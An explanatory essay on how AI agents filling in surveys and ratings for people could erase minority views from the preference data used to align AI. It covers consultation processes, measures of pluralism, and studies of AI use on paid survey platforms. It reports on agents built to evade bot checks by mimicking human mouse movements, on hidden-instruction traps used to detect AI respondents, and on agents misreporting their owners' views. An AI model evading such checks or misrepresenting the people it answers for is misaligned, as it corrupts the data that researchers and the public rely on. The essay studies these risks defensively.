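# How AI agents that answer for people could erase minority preferences from the data used to align AI

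## How do people's preferences reach an AI system, and where could an agent answer instead?

AI alignment means making AI systems behave the way people want. For the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this work happens late in training. By then the model can already answer a question in many styles and from many points of view, and its developer has to decide which to encourage. Developers make some of these decisions themselves and ask people about others. Paid workers compare answers, users rate them, and since 2023 several companies have asked samples of the public about AI behaviour. The resulting comparisons, ratings, votes and written comments are called preference data.

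An AI agent carries out tasks for somebody, often by operating a web browser, and it can fill in questionnaires there. If many people let agents answer for them, and the agents lean towards the most common answer, minority views would become rarer in the preference data before any training began. That would defeat pluralistic alignment, the aim of making AI reflect the range of human values and not only the average or the majority. How real the danger is depends first on how a person's answer reaches a model.

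### Four routes from a person to a model

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and wants a clear yes or no, is probably in a minority. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had members of the public rate criteria for a good answer to this question. On average, they marked a clear, one-sided stance as something to avoid (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026).

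She might be a paid annotator. A screen shows her two answers, one that comes down on a side and one that lists pros and cons, and she clicks the first. The developer pools her click with many others and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. In a common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

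P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training sets the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded clicks as closely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If one annotator in five wants the verdict, the balanced answer ends up about 1.4 points ahead, and a chatbot trained to score highly will tend to give everybody the balanced answer. The fifth annotator's preference only makes the gap a little smaller.

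Comparing model replies is repetitive work. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) paid US raters at least $15.50 an hour to chat with two models at once and pick the reply they preferred at each turn, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The researchers used these comparisons to evaluate finished models, but annotators who supply training data do much the same job. An annotator who wants to finish such a batch quickly has an obvious reason to let an agent choose.

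She can also express her preferences as an ordinary user, by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply. A developer can use these ratings to train a reward model, or treat them as a sign that a written rule needs changing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists user preferences and public feedback among the reasons the company keeps revising its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. An agent can end up giving these ratings without anybody deciding to delegate an opinion to it. If she asks an agent to research basic income and it questions the chatbot for her, she never sees the reply, and any rating of it comes from the agent.

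She could also join a public consultation and propose that the AI should give a clear opinion when a user asks for one. Other participants, or their agents, vote on the statement. If it passes, it becomes a line in a document that the developer trains the model to follow. Under Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a model compares pairs of answers and picks whichever fits a given principle better, and these picks replace the annotators' clicks. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts this as a gain in transparency, since the public can read and debate a list of principles but not the choices of crowdworkers. However, because one principle affects a great many comparisons, its supporters lose more when it fails than an annotator loses with a single click. Developers already use such documents. Anthropic publishes *Claude's constitution* in full, and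 OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised that company's rules around five values in October 2026.

The longest route goes through government. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Department of Commerce, had issued a request for information on the security of AI agents. In such a consultation, people send in comments, officials read and condense them, a rule or voluntary standard may follow, and companies adjust their products to it. Someone who wants AI systems to give verdicts on basic income would have to wait for a consultation on a more closely related subject, such as political neutrality. An agent could then write her comment from a one-line instruction.

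### What Collective Constitutional AI did with the public's answers

The best-documented case is a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that designs ways for the public to steer technology. Huang and colleagues believe the resulting language model was the first trained on principles from a public process.

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who had never come across generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and demands that training on principles could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

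To choose among the 275, the organisers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They then calculated each statement's "group-aware consensus" by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it. If 90 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged near-duplicates, reworded the statements as instructions beginning "Choose the response that", and trained a model on them. For comparison, they trained a second model on Anthropic's own principles, keeping everything else the same, including the human feedback data that made both models helpful. A real system can therefore draw on both annotators and a public vote.

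*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. That seems half right, because a dissenting group could block a principle but could not add one on its own. With two groups and a cut-off of 0.723, a statement needed at least 72.3 per cent agreement in each group, however keen the other group was. A view scattered thinly across both groups had no protection, since a statement that a tenth of each group supports scores 0.01. The process would also have poorly served anyone who wanted straight verdicts. The public's constitution stressed impartiality, and the model trained on it declined political questions more often than the comparison model did.

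### Alignment assemblies and the newer exercises

An alignment assembly, as the Collective Intelligence Project uses the term, is an organised process in which members of the public discuss or vote on how AI should behave. The experiment with Anthropic was one of five pilots on the 2023 roadmap in the project's *Alignment Assemblies*. In another, with OpenAI, members of the US public ranked the risks of language models that concerned them most. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) reports that the partners meant the list to inform model tests and release criteria. A third pilot drew participants from the White House's Summit for Democracy, and a fourth was about how Creative Commons should respond when developers train AI on openly licensed work.

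The fifth, Taiwan's, adapted vTaiwan, an existing process for consulting citizens on digital policy, and covered subjects including copyright, compensation, bias and public services. *Alignment Assemblies*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, dates the partnership to May 2023 and presents it alongside the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act, which the cabinet was then drafting. The results were intended to structure an event called the Ideathon and then feed into government policy. Tracing a citizen's answer into a policy is much harder than tracing a vote into Anthropic's experiment, for which the organisers released the anonymised data.

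Public-input exercises by AI companies in 2025 and 2026 have been larger or more international, and where the organisers state how people took part, it was online. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to twenty prompts, ranked four candidate answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI does not say how they took part, but with people in so many countries, they almost certainly used their own devices. The company had a reasoning model rank the same answers by the Model Spec, found that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec. It adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

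Some uncommon views were later lost from those participants' answers, even though no agent had answered for them. Hitzig and colleagues published two versions of the criteria that participants had rated or written. The full version keeps about 15 per prompt, including criteria that contradict each other. The condensed version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria, and they say it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives". For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes a request for relevant Islamic context, and the condensed list does not. Yet the two versions matched the crowd's overall ranking of new answers about equally well, on 75 and 76 per cent of comparisons, so checking agreement with the crowd would not have revealed the loss.

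In the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India deliberated on how AI agents should behave. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes briefing materials, question sessions with experts and small-group discussions on an online platform, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft taking part in the forum. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were more open to riskier ones if the user had to give final approval. Meta hopes the format will serve as a blueprint for further consultation.

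Two recent Anthropic exercises collected people's attitudes rather than asking them for rules. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 through the online panel of the polling firm YouGov. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. Claude also sorted each person's main hope into a single category, a step where an unusual view can also be lost after the person has expressed it.

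### Four ways in which AI can be involved in an answer

People often run together several things under the heading of "AI answering surveys":

- An assisted answer is one that a person gives with help from AI. A participant in an assembly types "no lectures", has a chatbot turn it into a full sentence, and submits the sentence.
- A delegated answer is one that an AI agent chooses for a real person who asked it to respond. The essay *Who Answered This Survey?* imagines a store manager in Miami who starts a $2.50 survey after a long shift, meets an open-ended question, groans, and tells the agent in his browser to finish the rest.
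- A fabricated response goes in as a person's when no such person gave it or asked for it. In the same essay a bot farm records one woman taking a survey and replays her mouse movements, slightly altered, across a hundred accounts.
- A simulated respondent is a model that a researcher prompts to answer as a described person would. Argyle and colleagues did this in 2023, when they gave the language model GPT-3 demographic backstories and compared its answers with those of real groups.

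The manager and the bot farm are hypothetical, but they show why delegation is harder to handle than the other cases. An organiser who spots a fabricated response can delete it without wronging anyone. A simulated respondent misleads no one as long as the researcher labels it, and a person still chooses an assisted answer. The manager is a real person whom the organisers invited, and he is entitled to be counted. He also agreed to let the agent speak for him, much as he might send a proxy to a meeting. The organisers must therefore either drop a legitimate participant or record the agent's choice under his name.

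Deleting the agents' entries and keeping them can both hurt a minority. If people with uncommon views delegate more than others do, deletion reduces their share of the data. If their agents give the common answer, keeping the entries counts these people as holding the majority view. The line between assisting and delegating is also unclear, since a person who skims an agent's draft and presses "submit" has done something in between. The manager has little reason not to delegate, because a short paid survey looks like exactly the repetitive, low-risk task that the forum's participants were happy to give to agents. Any harm appears only when many people do the same.

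### The worry as a chain of four claims

For delegation to erase minority preferences from a trained model, four things have to be true together:

1. People delegate a substantial share of the answers that make up preference data.
2. Their agents favour typical answers, and so misreport owners (the people they answer for) who hold uncommon views more often than owners who hold common ones.
3. The loss survives aggregation, the step that turns many answers into scores or principles.
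4. The trained model shows it, by behaving differently from a model trained on what people would have said themselves.

The second claim is about the direction of the errors. Random errors alone would not erase a minority. If agents flipped one in ten answers to a yes-or-no question at random, a 20 per cent minority would appear in the data as 26 per cent.

The scoring rule from Anthropic's experiment can illustrate the third claim. In an invented example, 95 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other agree with a statement, which scores 0.57 and stays out of the constitution. If half of the second group then delegate to agents that always vote "agree", that group's agreement rises to 80 per cent. The score becomes 0.76 and the statement goes in, although the group's own votes would have kept it out. The example assumes that delegating doesn't change who is in each group, but it shows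 that a rule designed to protect dissent can't protect objections that are never recorded.

The fourth claim has some indirect support. The two models that Huang and colleagues trained differed only in their principles. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and its answers to political questions were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, so the principles affected the models' behavior. But the two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. Huang and colleagues also didn't directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution, so the loss of a single principle might be very hard to detect.

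There is no known case of delegated answers changing the result of an alignment assembly. This is weak reassurance, because the 2023 pilots took place before ordinary participants had agents that could use a browser for them, and in a newer exercise a competent delegated answer would look much like any other.

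## What would it mean to lose a minority preference?

Suppose half of a city's residents want many more car-free streets, 30 per cent want them with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to leave the streets as they are. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use these invented figures to show that a chatbot could represent the 20 per cent fairly in several ways. Each way relies on different information about that minority, so the damage from a faulty agent depends on which one the developer wants.

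### Three forms of pluralism

The usual definitions come from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, so it would describe all three positions on the streets. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
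- A steerable model answers faithfully from a viewpoint that somebody specifies. If a user says that access for people with limited mobility comes first, the answer follows from that.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If people asked it many times for a one-line verdict, it would defend the current streets one time in five.

For the Overton form, preference data has to show that a view exists and that real people hold it, but the exact count matters less. If agents cut the 20 per cent to 8, a developer could still find the position and teach the model to describe it. The steerable form needs data that shows which answers go together, because unconnected votes aren't enough to train a model to answer as a certain kind of person would. The distributional form needs accurate counts, so even a fall from 20 to 15 per cent is an error.

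None of the three is always desirable. Sorensen and colleagues note that an Overton model can create false balance, that steering can reduce groups to stereotypes, and that a distributional model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. Someone also has to choose the population whose opinions a distributional model should match.

### What researchers have built on the idea

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and found 29 that specified both a form of pluralism and a real human population to compare against. They classed 18 as distributional, 16 as steerable and only 4 as Overton, with some works counted under more than one form.

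One of the four is a test by Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They asked 1,208 people in the United States to write down their views on contested questions, vote on each other's statements and rate how well the answers of eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a view as covered if its holders rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The models, now dated, covered between 35 and 41 per cent of the views. On gun control there were six views, and an answer that covered only the largest (61 per cent of participants) and one small one (5 per cent) would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting the views by their number of holders would double the score to 0.66, because it lowers the penalty for leaving out small groups.

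Models that other raters judged more politically neutral tended to cover fewer views, although that comparison included only seven models. A bland answer can seem fair to everyone and still leave out some people's views. The test also depends on people's own statements and votes. If agents had supplied these and drifted towards the common view, some of the smaller groups might never have appeared in the data, and the test would not have marked a model down for ignoring them.

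*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to give a range of views. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise their outputs. However, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer views when they had information about the user's beliefs.

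The ordinary training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot seems to make steering worse. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict answers from a short description and a few earlier examples, often from the same person. The chatbot version was significantly less accurate than the raw model in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. The researchers then trained raw models on varied human answers, many of them grouped by person. On new tasks, these models mostly matched the original raw models in accuracy and assigned better probabilities to the possible answers. This remedy needs reliable records of what each person said, and those records could become less reliable if AI agents answer for people.

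Most work on the distributional form diagnoses the problem. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few papers try to make a model's answers match a distribution of human values. One that does, Modular Pluralism, weights each community's model by that community's share of the population. This assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

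A preference can also be lost before anyone answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the replies of 21 models, and found that the models' English replies matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When models produced four candidate replies independently, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. Asking for four replies with diverse values in a single prompt raised this to 60 per cent. Neither an annotator nor her faithful agent can choose a reply that isn't offered, so any estimate of the harm from delegation must exclude this earlier loss.

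### What 1,500 people asked for

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied what people say in their own words rather than which ready-made replies they choose. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should always behave. A researcher checked the answers against a list of values and marked each value that came up as wanted, unwanted or mixed. A language model did the same, and a second person independently coded a tenth of the answers. The two people agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the percentages are rough.

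Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached a quarter. But people meant different things by truth. Some wanted claims backed by expert consensus, others wanted all sides laid out so that they could make up their own minds, and some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. On a contested question, these requests can lead to quite different replies. If agents reduced them all to "be truthful", each answer would be true of the agent's owner, but the data would no longer show that the owners disagreed.

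People disagreed about other values. Of the 229 people who mentioned how human an AI should seem, 131 wanted it to be human-like, 76 did not, and 22 had mixed feelings. Guardrails, the limits on what a model will say or do, came up in 162 answers, with 106 people in favour, 38 against and 18 mixed. Some opponents called them censorship. One person described a chatbot that refused to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. A summary such as "wants fewer restrictions" would hardly convey that objection.

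The size of these minorities depends on who is counted. The 76 people who didn't want a human-like AI are 5 per cent of all respondents, 33 per cent of those who raised the subject and 37 per cent of those who took a clear side. People who didn't mention it may still have a view, since these were short, spontaneous answers. A minority share therefore means little without a specific question and a defined group of people who answered it.

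Many respondents also attached conditions to their preferences. One wanted an AI that "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". A choice between two replies can't record a condition like that, whether a person or an AI agent makes the choice.

### Numerical and demographic minorities

A minority preference is a view held by fewer people than the leading view on the same question. It differs from a demographic minority, which is a group of people, most of whom may side with the majority on any given question. The two can overlap, but demographics are often a poor guide to what one person wants. In an exploratory analysis, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for a helpful or friendly AI. Even so, many men want a friendly chatbot, and many women never mention it.

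Language models tend to exaggerate such differences. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer survey questions as real participants, based on their demographic details. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but explained up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. Chen and colleagues describe this as the opposite of flattening, since the differences between groups grew. But exaggerating these differences can be just as bad for people who disagree with their own group.

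Suppose that 70 of the 100 people in one group agree with a statement, and 30 of the 100 in another. If every agent gives the most common answer in its owner's group, agreement becomes 100 in the first group and zero in the second. The total is still 100 out of 200, but the groups look more different than they are, and the views of the 60 people who disagreed with their group's majority are missing from the data. Group membership explains 16 per cent of the variation in the real answers and all of it in the agents' answers.

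The usual measures can also miss the opposite error. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) reports that simulated populations can get similar scores whether they shrink or exaggerate the differences between countries. In all eight combinations of four models and two subjects, the prompting method that those measures most often favoured shrank the differences most. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes evidence that models prompted with a demographic identity give answers closer to what outsiders imagine the group would say than to what its members do say. An agent with little information about its owner beyond such labels might therefore answer as a stranger would expect her to.

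### Four measures of loss

No single number captures all of this, but four simple ones cover most of it:

- The minority share, m, is the fraction of answers that express the minority view.
- Spread is how much the answers differ from one another. For a yes-or-no question coded as 0 and 1, the variance is m(1 − m), which is highest at an even split and zero when everybody agrees.
- The distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, or TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, where y runs over the possible answers. Statisticians call it total variation distance. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.
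- Person-by-person agreement is the fraction of people whose agent gives the answer they would have given themselves.

Suppose ten people split 7 to 3 on a question and their agents get two answers wrong. The result depends on whose answers they change:

| Answers changed | Minority share | Variance | Distance from the true split | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 100% |
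| One on each side | 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 80% |
| Two in the minority | 10% | 0.09 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Two in the majority | 50% | 0.25 | 0.2 | 80% |

If the agents change one answer in each direction, the totals still match, but two people in ten are misreported. Agreement alone can mislead too, because 80 per cent agreement could mean that the minority has almost vanished or that it has grown to half the group. Distance shows the size of the change but not its direction.

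The swap doesn't change the result of a single anonymous vote. It matters when organisers link each person's answers together, as they did in Anthropic's constitution experiment to sort participants into opinion groups, or when they report what younger and older people think.

Simulations often match a population's totals while predicting individuals' answers poorly. When Chen and colleagues asked the models for probabilities on US survey questions, the results were fairly close to the population's real distribution. But when predicting individuals' answers, the best model was only as accurate as a simple table of what people with the same demographics usually answer, at about 59 per cent. On questions from the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. An agent with access to its owner's messages and past choices has much more information,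 but matching totals wouldn't prove that it used that information well.

Rare answers need a separate check because a prediction can miss them and still be close to the overall distribution. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent over three answers, and a model that predicts 70, 30 and zero. The distance between the two distributions is only 0.1, but the prediction leaves out the answer given by one person in ten. Smaller losses are hard to detect in small samples. Among 100 randomly chosen people, the margin of error on a 10 per cent minority is about six points either way, so agents could halve that minority's share and the drop might look like chance.

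### Should every minority preference survive?

Some preferences ought to lose. One PRISM respondent thought an AI should allow "supposed 'hate speech'", and another wanted it never to refuse a topic. A developer can consider those wishes and reasonably decide that the risk to other people matters more. A process may also set out to find common ground. In their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues mention a DeepMind model that drafted consensus statements, which participants preferred to statements individuals had written, and Twitter's Community Notes, which relies on agreement between users who often disagree. An assembly that publishes only its points of broad agreement has done nothing wrong if that was its purpose. Wu and Bodhwani ask only that developers say whether they are estimating public opinion or deliberately transforming it.

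This objection seems right, so a model's failure to follow a 5 per cent view is weak evidence that anything went wrong. But a view has to be recorded before it can be outweighed. Suppose seven people would score reply A at 10 and three would score it at 2, while all ten would score reply B at 6. A wins if the rule is to pick the highest average, 7.6 against 6. B wins if the rule is to pick the reply that is better for whoever is worst served, 6 against 2. People can argue about which rule is fairer. But if the three dissenters' agents also score A at 10, A wins under both rules and nobody finds out that the three disagreed.

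Some views would lose under any sensible rule, so a faulty agent that misreports them doesn't change the immediate result. But the error can still matter later, when people revisit the decision. OpenAI, for example, can return to the changes it deferred after its 2025 consultation because the disagreements are on record.

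## How often does AI already answer for people?

On most paid online survey platforms in spring 2026, people often let a chatbot help with written answers, but few seemed to hand the whole survey to an AI agent. That may change. There is hardly any evidence about paid annotators. For public consultations, there are some striking cases but no reliable estimate of how often AI answers for people.

Published figures range from under 1 per cent to over 80 per cent. Much of that variation comes from differences in where researchers looked and what they counted.

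### Estimates from paid surveys

Most of the evidence comes from websites where people do short tasks for money. Two that come up repeatedly are Prolific, which caters to academic researchers, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace whose data had a poor reputation well before chatbots.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues reported signs of AI in up to 45 per cent of submissions to their own lab's studies (*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, 2025). Xu and Malkin designed a survey to catch AI use on Prolific and MTurk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Two larger projects looked for full agents (Gordon and colleagues, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, 2026; Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 2026).

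| Source | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific, pilot study | People who copied or pasted anything on a page with an open-ended question | 45% |
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific, main study, about 1,000 people | People who tried to copy or paste after the researchers had blocked it | 4.7% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 50 people, July–August 2025 | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admitted AI use | 8% |
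| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, 49 people, July–August 2025 | The same | 84% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Nine platforms, about 4,800 people, posted April 2026 | People flagged by an automated check for agents | 1% or less on each |
| Gordon and colleagues | MTurk, about 400 people, posted April 2026 | The same | 11–16% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Seven platforms, 2026 | People who failed tests meant to tell humans from agents | 6–41% |
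| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | People tested in person, 2026 | The same | 2.4% |

### Help with writing

The 45 per cent is best read as an upper limit. Some answers in Rilla and colleagues' studies were plainly machine-written, including one with a claim not to experience confusion "in the same way humans do". But people also copy text to look up a word, or paste in answers they drafted elsewhere. In Xu and Malkin's data, 61 of 199 participants copied or pasted something, but only 46 met a stricter standard for suspicion.

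For their main study, Rilla and colleagues added bot checks, blocked pasting and hid an instruction in white text that people couldn't see but software could read. Sixteen participants (1.6 per cent) followed the hidden instruction. Only two of them also scored low on an automated bot check, so the tests mostly flagged different people. A few other participants passed every test but gave identical nonsensical answers.

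Xu and Malkin paid US participants $1.25 for a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use when a participant copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted it. One participant pasted an answer that included the words "Ask ChatGPT", then deleted those words before submitting.

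The method counts any open-ended answer that a language model helped to write, and it can't distinguish an opinion that a chatbot tidied up from one that it invented. The Prolific rate of 8 per cent represents only four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 per cent. The MTurk rate is far too high to be chance, but it may have as much to do with MTurk as with AI. About 41 per cent of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which could mean that groups were working together or that one person was running several accounts.

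Pasted text doesn't show who chose a participant's multiple-choice answers. This is a more serious limitation for preference data, because annotators and voters mostly supply clicks. Xu and Malkin included a simple reading question that three current chatbots all answered correctly. Only 67 per cent of the suspected AI users got it right, against 91 per cent of the others. So some suspected users probably used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves without paying much attention. Their careless votes would be bad data, but they wouldn't have been delegated to AI. The comparison is partly between platforms, however, because 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk.

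Other estimates have similar problems. Xu and Malkin's review of earlier work includes a focus-group study whose researchers suspected about 21 per cent of participants of using AI because their texts were so alike, and a survey in which 34 per cent said they had used it. How many people admit to using AI depends heavily on the setting. In Xu and Malkin's own study, nobody on Prolific admitted to using a language model, not even the five people their copy-and-paste rules had flagged across three versions of the survey. On MTurk, 39 per cent admitted it in the standard version, although some may have been clicking at random.

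### Attempts to reduce it

Xu and Malkin also tried to discourage people from using AI. They told one group of 50 people on Prolific that it was very important to collect the real opinions of real people, and asked them to agree not to use AI. Nobody in that group looked suspicious, compared with four people who got the standard version. The difference is encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

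A longer survey did not tempt more people into using AI, although the researchers had expected it to. In a ten-minute version, with pay raised in proportion, they suspected one person in 50 of using it. It is also unclear whether AI saved anyone time. The suspected users took about ten minutes on the shared questions, compared with six for everyone else, though this difference too could be due to chance.

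On MTurk, the researchers blocked copying and pasting, and estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants may still have used AI. This estimate isn't comparable with the 84 per cent figure, because blocking paste also disabled their main way of detecting AI. Of the participants, 29 per cent gave one-word or irrelevant replies, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Another 14 per cent left no record of their typing, perhaps because they had tampered with the page.

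Organisers of a consultation could easily make the same polite request. Blocking paste seems a worse option. Participants who can't use a chatbot may put in no more thought than before, and anyone who drafted a careful comment in another program would have to retype it.

### Can a full agent take a survey?

Xu and Malkin found no sign that agents were operating a browser for participants in the summer of 2025. This is unsurprising, because Perplexity didn't release its AI browser, Comet, to the general public until that October, and browser agents from Anthropic and Google came later.

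In February 2026, researchers tested Perplexity's agent, Claude and Gemini on their own survey, 270 times in all. When told only to fill out the standard version, Perplexity's agent finished all ten attempts and Claude finished five of ten, while Gemini always refused. When the instruction included an opinion, such as being "super against new technology", Claude and Perplexity's agent each finished nine times out of ten. A person delegating a survey to an agent might give a similar instruction, using one line to represent all her views.

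When the survey included a request for human answers, Claude declined all 30 attempts and Perplexity declined 23 of 30. Both were also less likely to finish when told to avoid detection, apparently because the instruction drew attention to the need for authentic answers. Delegation may therefore be rare partly because of choices made by a few AI companies. Those choices could change with the next release, and they don't bind people who build their own agents.

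Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers online surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) reports that it passed 99.8 per cent of quality checks. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the agent imitates a person's mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human.

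### How many agents are there?

Gordon and colleagues tried to estimate how many survey participants are AI agents by recruiting 5,200 participants from ten platforms and running an automated check on each. Outside MTurk, the check flagged 1 per cent or fewer.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that, in a trial, the check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But with only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent, so the few flags outside MTurk could all be mistakes. The trial also used four well-known AI products and one agent that Prolific had built, so it doesn't show that the check would catch an agent designed to avoid detection, like Westwood's.

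Even the flagged responses on MTurk more likely came from the crude scripts that have filled in online surveys for decades than from modern AI. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots that Gordon and colleagues gave the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon and colleagues did find signs that people were using language models to improve their own answers, especially to open-ended or difficult questions. They concluded that differences in the quality of human answers across platforms mattered several times more than agents or AI help.

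Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' results look more alarming. The Association for Psychological Science gives the failure rates as 6 per cent on Prolific, 10 per cent on CloudResearch and 40 per cent on MTurk. These are rates of failing a test, though, and some people fail too. If p is the share of agents, t the chance that an agent fails and e the chance that a person does, then:

failure rate = p × t + (1 − p) × e

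If every agent fails and 2.4 per cent of people do, as in the in-person group, a 6 per cent failure rate on Prolific means that about 3.7 per cent of participants were agents. But people at home may be less careful than people sitting near a researcher. If 5 per cent of them fail, the estimate for Prolific drops to about 1 per cent, in line with Gordon and colleagues. If half the agents pass and only 2.4 per cent of people fail, the estimate rises to almost 8 per cent. The data don't show which estimate is right.

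The gap is harder to explain on MTurk. If 16 per cent of participants were agents and all of them failed, about 29 per cent of the human participants would also have to fail to produce a 40 per cent failure rate. That is possible. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, told the Association for Psychological Science that his team had interviewed suspected bots by video and found real people, many with poor English, who were taking surveys for the money. A person who asks a chatbot for help might also fail a test designed for agents.

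On the better platforms, full delegation to AI probably accounted for between almost none and a few per cent of survey responses in early 2026. The lower end seems more likely, but the evidence for it comes largely from a company with a stake in the result.

### The dispute between Westwood and his critics

Prolific funded Gordon and colleagues' study and built the detection tool. Andrew Gordon and one other author work for the company, and a third used to advise it. The academics on the team told Retraction Watch that Prolific hadn't paid them. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, objects that outside researchers can't verify the results because the company hasn't released the tool to them.

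Gordon also co-wrote the main reply to Westwood's paper, *Reply to Westwood*, with Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026). They declare that Gordon works for Prolific and that David Rothschild previously advised it. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026.

Rothschild and colleagues mainly argue that demonstrating what an agent can do is not evidence of how common agents are. They accuse Westwood of conflating people who get help from a language model, people who give an agent the link to a survey, and agents that hold accounts on a survey platform and work without human involvement. An agent working alone has the hardest job, because it would have to have a believable account history, pass checks on its device, and avoid answer patterns that would give it away across many surveys. They see no evidence that agents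 manage this at scale. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so each side says the other has withheld what outsiders need to check its results.

They are right about prevalence, and Westwood himself has said that rushing through surveys for money is probably still the most common form of fraud. But account checks are designed to catch invented participants and are much less use against delegation. A woman who joined Prolific three years ago, proved her identity and has answered honestly ever since has a believable history. If she gives her agent a survey link tonight, the platform has to notice that her behaviour has changed, and her record gives it little reason to suspect her.

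An alignment assembly that recruits members of the public for one occasion may be even more exposed to AI-generated answers, because it has no record of participants' past behaviour for comparison. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

### Paid annotators

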